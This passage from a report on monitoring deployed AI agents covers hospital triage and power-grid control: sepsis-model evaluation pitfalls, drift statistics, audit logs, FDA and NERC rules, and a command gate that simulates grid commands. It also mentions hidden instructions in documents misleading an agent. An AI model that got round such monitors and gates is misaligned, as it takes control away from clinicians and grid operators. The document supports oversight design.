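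Much of the gap came from how the onset of sepsis was defined. Epic had dated it to the moment when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers used an independent definition and ignored scores produced after a clinician had intervened. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment, by which point staff already suspected sepsis.

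If a triage agent's evaluation includes a blood test that a nurse ordered because the patient looked ill, the agent gets credit for the nurse's judgement. The log should therefore record when each input became available, and the evaluation should use only inputs available before the agent's decision.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC than the old one at every site (82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84%).

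The improved version reached hospitals slowly, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The new version's results also varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts, which they may learn to ignore.

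The researchers also describe how a live model's alerts can inflate its measured accuracy. Their definition of sepsis depends partly on whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a patient without sepsis may meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis diagnoses after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small here. A hospital can run the same check on a triage agent by looking for a jump in admissions or tests after the agent goes live.

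*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* put the combined AUC of Epic's first sepsis model at 65%. Epic responded that most of the studies reviewed had examined first-generation models, as Vaidya reported in TechTarget. That point is fair, and Epic also advises customers to validate models locally. Epic's response doesn't explain why the problem took three years to surface, though. Each hospital could have compared the alerts with its own sepsis cases, but few had a reason, or the staff, to do so.

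### How long it takes to notice a decline

In the earlier example of a faulty update, the agent under-triaged two patients an hour, and nurses noticed by the end of the shift. A smaller decline can go unnoticed for much longer.

Suppose 100 patients arrive each day and five of them are critical. In testing, the agent assigned 90% of critical patients to level 1 or 2. After an update, the figure falls to 80%. The agent now misses, on average, one critical patient a day instead of one every two days, and staff on any one shift are unlikely to notice.

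*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes treating this as a statistical test. The hospital asks whether the recent results are too poor to be bad luck for an agent that still detects 90%. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the fall. The test is one-sided because the hospital is looking only for a decline. The number of critical cases it needs is approximately:

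n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance before and after the fall. With five critical patients a day, the hospital needs about 14 days to collect 69 cases. By then, the agent will have missed about 14 critical patients, seven more than it would have missed at its rate before the update. If the hospital needs another three days to establish who was critical, it gets its answer on day 17.

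Larger failures show up sooner. If detection fell to 60%, about ten critical cases would be enough, which takes two days.

A decline is much harder to detect when it affects only a small group of patients. Suppose it affects only speakers of one language, who make up a tenth of arrivals. The hospital sees one critical patient from this group every two days, so the same test takes about 140 days. The decline is also hard to see in the overall figure, which falls only from 90% to 89%. Testing many groups produces more false alarms. With ten separate groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

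These calculations assume that the hospital learns about every critical patient. Suppose the agent detects 80 of 100 critical patients, and the hospital learns about only half of the 20 it missed. The hospital would then calculate a detection rate of 80 out of 90, or 89%, and might conclude that the agent is as good as it was in testing.

Hospitals that use the same agent could pool their data. Ten similar hospitals would collect 69 critical cases in less than a day and a half, and would need about two weeks for the small group. The provider is well placed to organise this if the hospitals can solve the privacy problems of sharing patient data. Pooling would hide a fault that affects only one hospital, such as a broken connection to its records.

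### Signals that arrive sooner

A hospital shouldn't wait two weeks if an earlier signal can reveal the same fault. No single signal covers everything.

| Signal | When the hospital has it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed lookups and empty inputs | Seconds | A broken connection to another system | Poor judgement on good data |
| Repeat checks by nurses | Minutes to hours | A wrong level, or a patient who is getting worse | Patients nobody checks again |
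| Share of patients at levels 1 and 2 | One or two days | A sudden change in the agent's behaviour | Errors in a small group, or errors that cancel out |
| Independent review of a sample | Days | Poor judgement | Rare errors |
| Intensive care, surgery or death | Days to weeks | Serious under-triage | Patients whose later care the hospital never hears about |

The share of patients at each level is useful because every arrival provides data, not only the critical ones. If the agent normally gives 20% of patients level 1 or 2 and the share drops to 12%, the same kind of test needs about 136 arrivals to detect the change, which takes less than a day and a half. Patients may be less ill that week, so the drop doesn't prove the agent is wrong. But if it starts within hours of an update, the hospital has good reason to return to the old version while it investigates.

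The hospital could also run several models on the same patient and treat disagreement as a warning. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) discusses this kind of monitoring for AI that reads medical images. The method needs no outcome data, but models with similar training may give the same wrong answer.

Faulty connections deserve particular attention because software can catch them before they affect the patient. Duke University's innovation institute found such a fault in Scout, an agent that searches patient records. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a sub-agent could fail after starting to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, when the sub-agent's turn ended, so it could in principle have answered without any. The developers moved the check to just before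 the final answer and added two tests that run before every release.

The rule suggested earlier for trace T-4471 works the same way. It requires a successful medication lookup before the triage agent sets a level. If the lookup fails, the software can send the patient to a nurse.

### Stanford's framework

Signals are useful only if somebody has to act on them. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework that Stanford Health Care uses for this purpose. It covers three things:

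- **System integrity:** whether the software runs without errors, and whether changes in other hospital systems have disrupted it.
- **Performance:** whether its output remains accurate as patients and medical practice change.
- **Impact:** whether it still benefits patients and clinicians.

For each AI system, a monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must respond to a change and what that person should do. The last two items are what many monitoring plans lack. For the example agent, a plan might look like this:

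| | Measure | Review | Who responds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | More than 2% of record lookups fail in 15 minutes | Continuous | Engineer on call and nurse in charge | Nurses take over triage until the lookups work |
| Performance | Detection of critical patients falls below 85% | Weekly | Head of the emergency department | Require approval for every level 3 to 5 |
| Impact | Critical patients wait no less time than before | Quarterly | Hospital's AI committee | Change how staff use the agent, or retire it |

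Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report what happened when Stanford monitored its language-model tools in this way. Seven of the tools perform fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. An eighth, ChatEHR, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record.

Integrity was the easiest part to monitor. The fixed tools log response times and error codes, and they produced few errors in more than 7,500 jobs. Stanford also keeps a set of test cases with clinician-approved answers. It reruns them whenever a provider updates or withdraws a model, and periodically re-extracts some patient data to check whether the data feed has changed. A hospital could do the same with old triage cases.

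Performance was harder to measure. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's suggestions that they gave feedback on. That figure doesn't measure how often the tool missed suitable patients, which is the equivalent of under-triage. Some tools had no performance figure because Stanford introduced them before it consistently collected feedback.

ChatEHR also got little feedback: only about 5% of users gave any, and two-thirds of it was positive. When the team checked 719 ChatEHR summaries against the patients' records, it found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Some of these may have been trivial, but a hospital that relied on users' ratings would have had little idea of the error rate. Triage nurses are busier than most of those users, so their silence would be even weaker evidence that a triage agent is working well.

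The impact figures showed that only 20% of the patients whom the hospice tool flagged and a clinician confirmed received a referral to inpatient hospice care. An accurate suggestion may change little if nobody acts on it or the right service has no room.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes effort and money that smaller hospitals may not have, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample in 2024 monitored their AI after introducing it, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes to save work by monitoring abilities that many tools share, such as summarising, instead of monitoring every tool separately. It keeps individual monitoring for high-risk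 uses, which would surely include a triage agent.

### Connecting the records

US hospitals already have to record who uses patient data. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires "audit controls", meaning technical or procedural ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. It also requires a unique identifier for each user. The rule doesn't specify what each log entry must contain. Its purpose is to protect the data, not to check clinical decisions, so a hospital could comply fully and still be unable to explain why its agent chose level 3.

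Many health-record systems exchange data through the FHIR standard, which includes a format for audit entries called AuditEvent. An entry can contain the time, the action, the record involved, whether the action succeeded and who or what took part. FHIR uses the term "agent" for every participant, including nurses, programs and devices, so searching the audit log for agents will not single out the AI.

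| What an investigator needs | AuditEvent |
|---|---|
| The agent read the medication list at 14:02 | Standard fields |
| The lookup failed | Standard field |
| The agent acted for the head of the department | Possible, if the hospital records it consistently |
| Model and prompt version | No dedicated field, but the hospital can add details |
| The patient's words and the model's output | Better kept in the agent's own trace |

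The simplest way to link the patient's record to the agent's trace is to add the trace number, T-4471, to every audit entry the agent causes. An investigator can then start from the record and find the trace. Because the health-record system writes the audit entries, they also provide the necessary second record, independent of the agent's log.

A trace can be split into logs with different levels of detail. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent that works during medical appointments. Its short summaries record how long each cycle took and how much text the model processed, while separate logs hold each request and response. Staff can check the summaries every day and open the full logs only when a clinician reports a problem. Hyperscribe also retries failed calls up to three times. A triage agent's log should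 include such retries, because a rising number may be the first sign that a connection is failing.

The most important addition is a record of what happened to each patient later. Each night, a program could look up every patient the agent had assessed and add to the trace any change of triage level, transfer to intensive care, emergency surgery, death or return visit. The hospital has to decide how long to wait before it treats a case as complete. If it waits only one day, it will miss many serious outcomes, but if it waits 30 days, the results will arrive too late to be much help in dealing with a faulty update. It can calculate a provisional figure after three days and a final one after 30.

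The same program can calculate results by age, sex, ethnicity, language and main complaint. It takes months to collect enough data on small groups for a statistically clear result, so the hospital should also review individual under-triage cases from those groups in the meantime.

### FDA rules on updates and monitoring

In the United States, software that decides how urgently patients need care is generally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The law exempts some software that supports health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An advisory tool might qualify, depending on its design, but the example agent would not because it sets urgency levels by itself. The EU classes AI for emergency triage as high-risk.

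A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also let it get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the manufacturer describes in its original application the changes it intends to make and how it will carry out and monitor them. As long as it follows the plan, it can then retrain the model on more data, for example, without new authorisation.

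This works well for a manufacturer that trains its own model, but less well for a triage product built on another company's language model. The manufacturer may not know what changed in a new version, so it could hardly have described the change years before. Like the trading firm, the manufacturer can fix the model version by contract, then test any replacement on old triage cases before hospitals receive it. A hospital that edits the agent's instructions may also take the agent outside what the FDA reviewed.

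After a device is on the market, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm. A hospital must report a death within ten working days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to it, and manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries. Both periods begin when someone learns of a possible connection, so if a patient dies after waiting too long and nobody suspects the triage level the agent assigned, nobody will file a report. For the reporting duty to be effective, the hospital therefore has to link its own triage decisions to outcomes.

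### A concrete set of rules

In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes writing an agent's limits in a file that both people and software can read. One example card is for a triage assistant that only gives advice. The card is a single author's proposal, and its evaluation checks whether the file is consistent, not whether it protects patients. It is still useful because it gives specific numbers.

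| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| The assistant may propose a routine level | Vital signs present, risk score below 0.6, confidence at least 0.8, no warning sign |
| A clinician must take over | Any warning sign, confidence below 0.8, any missing vital sign, or chest pain at age 65 or over |
| Forbidden | Diagnosing and prescribing |
| Log fields include | Rule applied, confidence, number of missing vital signs, age, urgency category, model version |
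| Other alarms | Intake takes over 300 seconds, or the measure of bias between groups reaches 0.1 |
| Storage and review | Keep logs for 365 days, review every 14 days |
| Targets over 30 days | Median handover to a clinician within 15 minutes, and clinicians judge 90% of handovers justified |

The card would have helped the man in trace T-4471. At 58 he was too young for the chest pain rule, but he would have been sent to a clinician straight away because nobody had measured his pulse or blood pressure when the agent set level 3. The hospital would still have missed the failed medication lookup, because the listed log fields would not have revealed it.

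Writing rules this precisely also exposes gaps and conflicts. Suppose a 50-year-old has complete vital signs, a risk score of 0.7, a confidence of 0.9 and no warning sign. The risk is too high for a routine proposal, but none of the published rules for handing over applies. A 70-year-old with chest pain and a low risk score meets the conditions for both a routine proposal and a handover. The software needs a default for such cases, and in triage the safe default is to call a clinician.

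A median target of 15 minutes allows half of the patients to wait longer, while Hong Kong's target for level 2 is 10 minutes for each patient. The 90% target could make the agent more dangerous, because the easiest way to meet it is to hand over only the obvious cases, and patients whom the agent wrongly keeps in the queue don't count against it. A hospital should also set a target for the share of critical patients the agent detects, and accept many unnecessary handovers to meet it. In the example department, a 30-day window would contain about 150 critical patients, enough to notice a fall in that share from 90% to 80%, but only about 15 from a group that makes up a tenth of arrivals.

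## What does monitoring a grid agent require?

A power company measures its network every few seconds, so it usually learns of a bad switching command much sooner than a hospital learns of a bad triage decision. But monitoring can fail when operators most need it. In 2003, operators in Ohio lost their alarms without noticing, and a regional blackout followed within two hours. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, investigators could not establish why some power stations had disconnected, because the recordings were missing. An AI agent caused neither blackout, but a grid agent would rely on the same kinds of measurements and alarms.

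### The layers of a grid control system

Engineers often describe operational technology with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The table's last column follows guidance on AI in operational technology issued in December 2025 by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies.

| Level | On the power grid | Existing or possible uses of AI |
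|---|---|---|
| 0. Field devices | Sensors, switches, transformers | Supplying data to train models |
| 1. Local controllers | Protection relays, voltage regulators, units that pass on a substation's data and commands | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies |
| 2. Local supervision | Software that displays measurements and sends commands | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3. Site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, support for operators | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions |
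| 4 and 5. Business networks | Planning, purchasing, office work | Language models and agents |

The agencies place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control system. The example grid agent doesn't fit this arrangement because it needs live measurements from the lower levels, and the version that acts also sends commands to them.

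A regional control room relies on two main pieces of software. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements from substations and sends commands to them. The energy management system interprets the measurements. Its state estimator combines thousands of imperfect readings into the most consistent picture of the whole network. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each important line or power station in turn to check that the rest of the network could cope, which engineers call the N-1 test.

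Many processes on the grid are too fast for an operator or a language model. The times below are typical and vary between networks.

| Process | Typical time | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short circuit | About 0.1 seconds | Protection relay |
| Correcting a power station's voltage or speed | Under a second to several seconds | Local controller |
| Balancing supply and demand | A new signal every few seconds | Central control program |
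| Relieving an overloaded line | Minutes | Operator |
| Choosing which power stations produce how much | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Dispatch program |
| Approving repairs and planned outages | Hours to months | Planning staff |

A language model that takes several seconds to answer can help with the last three. It cannot replace a protection relay, which should keep working whatever the agent does.

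### Current uses of machine learning and language models

Machine learning is already established in grid forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the Texas grid operator's tools for predicting how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. The tools update their forecasts hourly, and the shortest forecast covers the next two hours in five-minute steps. Most of the models average their predictions, which reduces the effect of one poor model.

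ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in electricity prices. Most of the pricing anomalies came from wrong input data, and some could go undetected for more than six months under the existing fixed rules. An agent that reads the same data could repeat such an error in every recommendation.

ERCOT listed only possible uses for language models, such as recommending which customers to disconnect in an emergency. It warned that the models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to the physics of the grid. The US national laboratory NREL has worked on eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms. This project, GridCompanion and the Californian outage reviewers described earlier suggest that language models are entering the control room as advisers, but none of them provides evidence about an agent that operates switches.

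### Three kinds of measurement

A grid operator can check an agent's account of events against three existing sources.

**Telemetry** is the stream of readings that SCADA collects, typically every two to ten seconds, including voltages, power flows and switch positions. A disturbance that lasts half a second can fall between two readings. SCADA also logs commands, and investigators need this second record to find commands missing from the agent's own trace.

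**Phasor measurement units** take 30 to 60 readings a second and stamp each with satellite time. They measure the angle of the voltage wave, which is how far it has advanced through its cycle. Power generally flows from places where the wave is ahead to places where it lags, so a growing difference in angle between two regions can warn of trouble. The units keep time to about a millionth of a second because small clock errors distort the measured angle. On a 50-hertz grid, one cycle of 360 degrees takes 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the angle by 18 degrees, enough to hide a serious problem or cause a false alarm.

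**Disturbance recorders** capture the shape of the voltage and current waves around a fault, often with thousands of samples a second. They help engineers work out why a relay disconnected equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, requires them at selected locations, with clocks accurate to within two milliseconds. Engineers can therefore use two recordings to establish which event came first only if the events are more than four milliseconds apart.

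These instruments record what the grid did but not why an agent proposed a command, so the utility also needs the agent's trace.

### The alarm system that failed in 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A task force of the two governments traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not know its alarm software had failed.

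The alarm software stalled at 14:14 and stopped alerting operators with sounds and messages when equipment changed state. At 14:41 the server that ran it failed. A backup server took over, but it inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff received an automatic message about the servers and restarted them at 15:08. The restart didn't fix the alarms, and the staff didn't check with the control room whether they were working.

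Between 15:05 and 15:41, three important lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies phoned about problems they could see on their screens, but FirstEnergy's operators gave these calls too little weight, partly because their own system showed nothing wrong. They apparently didn't recognise the alarm failure until about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after it began. At 16:06 a fourth major line disconnected, and the failures spread across the region within minutes.

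Separately, the state estimator at the regional coordinator, which was responsible for monitoring several utilities, gave a bad result at 12:15 because of a wrong input. An analyst switched off the estimator's automatic runs, corrected the error and forgot to switch them back on. After another wrong input, the estimator did not work fully again until 16:04, two minutes before the final collapse began.

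An agent that summarised FirstEnergy's alarms would have received none that afternoon, so it would probably have reported no problems, with a complete log and sound reasoning. A heartbeat signal might have continued despite the alarm failure, so the planted tests described earlier would have been a better safeguard. If FirstEnergy had sent an artificial alarm from a substation to the operator's screen every five minutes, the operators would have known of the failure by about 14:19, 46 minutes before they lost the first of the three lines.

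The agent should receive the age of every measurement and the result of the latest test alarm. If a measurement or the test result is out of date, the agent's software should stop it from proposing anything and tell the operator why. The test program also has to run on separate equipment, because FirstEnergy's backup developed the same fault as the system it was backing up.

### The recordings missing in 2025

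The blackout of 28 April 2025 left operators far less time. The first of three large groups of generators disconnected at 12:32:57 and the third at 12:33:17, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An operator receiving one telemetry reading every four seconds would have had about six readings in those 24 seconds.

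Excessive voltage drove the collapse. Each generator that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so its loss pushed the voltage up and disconnected others. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. They also had no live view of the gap between the voltage support the system needed and what generators supplied, pv magazine reported. A grid agent given only the standard voltage readings would have missed that gap too.

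According to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), the panel investigating the blackout could not identify why some generators had disconnected beforehand, because their owners had no fault recordings. The panel also had difficulty establishing the exact sequence of events because some clocks did not agree closely enough. Some events happened in parts of the network that the transmission operators could not fully observe.

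Spain's own investigation met similar problems. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) describes measuring equipment with wrong settings and companies that lacked the equipment to supply detailed data. Solar or wind farms often share a connection to the grid, and some owners did not know what the shared equipment had measured. A few companies had to hire outsiders to collect and analyse their data.

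Even existing recordings were slow to arrive. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E wrote to the Spanish government that distribution companies and generators were reluctant to share data and cited confidentiality (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). The Spanish committee sent 770 requests for information. It asked 67 companies for permission to publish their data, and one agreed.

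The evidence on how far phasor measurements fell short is mixed. The trade website Digital Substation says there were too few phasor measurement units to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout. An independent analysis by NREL had to rely on measurements from elsewhere in Europe because the units in its data sources that were near the problem area were offline. But Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) states that the Spanish grid operator's own units had detected even small oscillations that morning. The clearer failure was at the edges of the network, where generators disconnected and nobody had recorded why.

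Before a utility lets a grid agent act, it should list the recordings it would need from other companies. If the agent asks a solar farm to change its output and the farm disconnects, the utility's own logs will show the request and the loss of power, but not whether the request caused the disconnection. To determine that, the utility needs the farm to have a working recorder and a synchronised clock, and to agree beforehand to hand over the data.

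### What the nine agencies and NERC recommend

The guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners covers predictive models, language models and agents. Several of its recommendations apply directly to the example agent.

The agencies advise operators to log and monitor the inputs and outputs of every AI component. The log should identify each component separately from people and ordinary machines. This is difficult for the advisory agent because when an operator accepts its proposal and enters the command, SCADA records only the operator's account. An investigator reading the command log can't tell which commands began with the agent. The utility can solve this by adding the agent's identifier and trace number to the command.

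Operators should also set safe operating bounds for equipment and use them to detect drift, unsafe model changes and security problems. They should set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies leave the numbers to each operator. A utility using the example agent might return to manual control if the simulator rejects three of the agent's last 20 proposals, or if the agent's measurements are more than 30 seconds old.

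To keep intruders out, the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control system without giving the AI permanent access to it. They recommend one-way transfer for data going to a business network, which special hardware can enforce by making it physically impossible to send anything back. An advisory agent can work behind such a link because a person reads its proposal and enters the command separately. An agent that issues commands itself needs a second channel into the control system, which is the kind of route the one-way link removes.

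The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because the models can produce plausible but false information. By safety, the agencies mean physical safety, such as preventing injury and damage to equipment.

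Whether the guidance rules out the acting grid agent depends on what counts as a safety decision. Reconnecting a line that a crew is repairing could kill someone, so deciding whether to allow it is clearly a safety decision, but choosing between two remedies that have already passed separate safety checks arguably isn't. A utility could therefore let a language model suggest a remedy while conventional software and people decide whether it is safe. That is a reasonable reading of the guidance, but the arrangement works only if the conventional checks don't rely on the agent's own description of the network.

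NERC took a similar position a year earlier. Its November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations leaves the final decision to the human operator. The paper is only advisory and predates much of the recent progress in agents, but the 2003 and 2025 blackouts both support its caution. An operator with the final say needs working alarms and enough time to act. FirstEnergy's operators lacked working alarms in 2003, and Spain's lacked enough time in 2025.

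More recently, NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, have mostly treated AI as a consumer of electricity. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites by the end of the year, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. NERC submitted proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These rules don't govern AI that helps run the grid, but they affect its work. NERC has seen large sites cut their demand within seconds, which could make an agent's information about the network wrong before its command takes effect.

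### What the security standards record

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for the computer systems most important to the North American grid. According to a post on Energy Central, an industry website, almost all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. Three of the standards still determine much of what a utility would know about a grid agent.

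**CIP-007** requires utilities to log successful and failed logins and detected malicious software on their more important systems. Control centres generally keep these logs for at least 90 days, and staff at the most critical sites review a summary or sample at least every 15 days. The standard is designed to catch intruders. If an agent logs in with valid credentials and opens the wrong switch, the required log shows an ordinary successful login. Ninety days is also a short time to keep an agent's trace, since the Iberian panel took almost eleven months to publish its final report.

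**CIP-010** covers changes to software. A utility records a baseline configuration for each system and must authorise and document any change to it. For the most critical systems, staff test changes before making them and check for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days.

**CIP-015** covers network traffic inside the protected zone, whereas older rules focused on the zone's boundary. FERC approved the standard in 2025, and the first deadline for utilities is in October 2028. They will have to collect traffic data, detect unusual activity and assess it. The traffic data could provide another independent record to compare with a grid agent's log. But this monitoring may not flag a harmful command sent by the usual route in the usual format.

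FERC approved 11 further revised CIP standards in March 2026. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* explains that they let utilities securely use virtual machines, simulated computers that share hardware. A separate change requires stronger remote passwords and intrusion detection at less critical sites. These changes may make it easier to host an agent, but they don't require utilities to log its prompts or decisions.

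### Can a model change without changing the baseline?

*AI Change Management for Utilities*, a post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues that a vendor's model update can change an AI tool's behaviour without changing the CIP-010 baseline. Ampyx sells advice on such problems, so its claim is worth checking against the standard.

The version of CIP-010 now in force lists five items for the baseline: the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software with version numbers, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. Whether a change to the model appears in the baseline depends on how the utility obtains the model.

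| Change | Does the baseline change? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new software version that contains a new model | Yes | Not needed |
| The vendor replaces the model file but keeps the version number | Possibly not | A hash of the model file |
| The vendor updates a model on its own servers | No | The name of the responding model, and tests of its behaviour |
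| Staff rewrite the agent's prompt or connect a new data source | Usually not | Version numbers for prompts and sources |
| The vendor turns on a new feature in an approved product | Often not | A regular comparison of the agent's actual permissions with its approved ones |

The claim is therefore correct for several common arrangements, most clearly when the vendor hosts the model, but wrong when the utility installs the model as a new software version. Hosted models are also less likely to run inside the systems that CIP protects, since ERCOT notes that the standards' definitions may need revision before those systems can use cloud computing. For now, the gap mainly affects advisory tools outside the protected zone. These tools can still influence the grid because an operator may act on a recommendation that changed overnight.

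CIP-010 requires the utility to check that a change has not weakened its security controls, but it does not require anyone to check whether the agent still gives good advice. A new model could pass every security test and still recommend the wrong switch.

The utility can cover both problems with a fixed set of test cases, much as Stanford does for its medical tools. Suppose engineers save 200 past overloads and the agent proposes an acceptable remedy for 190 of them, or 95%. Chance alone would rarely push the result below about 92%. If it drops to 85%, something has changed, whether or not the vendor has announced it. The utility should run these tests every day on a hosted model, and before installation on a model that will run on its own servers. It also needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes, because a daily test can miss a fault that affects only rare cases.

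### Simulating each command before execution

In a safe design for the example agent, software outside the agent simulates every command before it reaches a switch or power station. The agent works outside the control system and receives measurements through a one-way link. It can send proposals only to a separate program, the command gate, which accepts a fixed form with the device, operation, trace number and expiry time. Since the gate accepts no free text, instructions hidden in a document can't pass through it, though they can still lead the agent to make a bad proposal.

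| Step | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freshness | Measurements are recent, the state estimator works and the last test alarm arrived | Refuse all proposals and alert the operator |
| 2. Permission | The agent may operate this device, and no crew is working on the line | Refuse |
| 3. Simulation | Line flows and voltages stay within limits after the command | Refuse and return the reason |
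| 4. N-1 test | The network could still survive the loss of any one important component | Refuse and return the reason |
| 5. Approval | An operator approves the exact command | Let the proposal expire |
| 6. Last look | No relevant switch or flow has changed since the simulation | Simulate again |
| 7. Result | Measurements after the command match the prediction | Stop the agent and hand over to the operator |

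Existing software can do much of this work. Operators use contingency analysis to test possible failures, and many control systems make them select and confirm a device before operating it. Monitoring an agent also requires adding the gate, the link to the agent's trace and a rule that no proposal can skip a step.

Suppose line A carries 520 megawatts (MW) and its limit is 500. The agent proposes to open line B, which carries 200 MW, so that power takes other routes. For a quick estimate, engineers calculate the flow on each remaining line as:

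flow after = flow before + d × flow on the opened line

Here d is the share of the opened line's power that moves to the line being checked. It is negative if the flow on the checked line falls. For line A, d is −0.25, so the flow falls by 50 MW to 470 MW. For line C, d is 0.6, so the flow rises by 120 MW, from 310 MW to 430 MW. Both lines are then within their limits, so the proposal passes step 3.

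The gate then simulates the loss of line D, which would carry 150 MW. It compares the result with a second remedy, which lowers a power station's output by 100 MW and raises production elsewhere.

| | Limit | Now | B opened | B opened, then D lost | Station reduced | Station reduced, then D lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 500 MW | 520 | 470 | 485 | 480 | 495 |
| Line C | 450 MW | 310 | 430 | **490** | 300 | 330 |

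The first proposal, opening line B, would relieve line A more than the second and cost almost nothing. But if line D then failed, line C would be overloaded by 40 MW and might disconnect too. The gate therefore rejects the first proposal and sends the second to the operator. Without this check, the agent might have persuaded a busy operator to accept its first choice by explaining it fluently.

This estimate covers only power flows, so the gate also needs a full simulation of voltages. In the hours before the Iberian blackout, for example, the Spanish and French operators calmed the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing the flow between their countries. These measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to push it up. The voltage was still within the permitted range at that point, so a gate that checked each command only against the official limits would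 have approved the measures.

The simulator must also model how equipment actually behaves. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network. Yet when the first large group of generators disconnected, the voltage on the transmission side of its transformer was only 417.9 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The transformer's protection had reacted to excessive voltage. A simulator that assumed every generator would stay connected up to 435 kilovolts would have shown a safety margin that didn't exist. Utilities therefore need the actual protection settings from generators, and should make the gate stricter wherever they don't have them.

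The first step would have mattered most on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. A gate that refuses every command when the latest state estimate is more than five minutes old would have kept an agent at the regional coordinator idle for most of that afternoon. This would have been inconvenient, but staff would also have learned from the refusals that the estimator was switched off.

These checks take time. In the earlier example, an overloaded line disconnects after ten minutes, and a power station needs eight minutes to reduce its output. Suppose detection takes 5 seconds, the agent 20, the simulations 30 and the operator 60. The remedy takes effect after 9 minutes and 55 seconds, five seconds before the line disconnects. The utility should start the process earlier, when a forecast first shows that the line is heading for its limit, rather than save time by leaving out the N-1 test.

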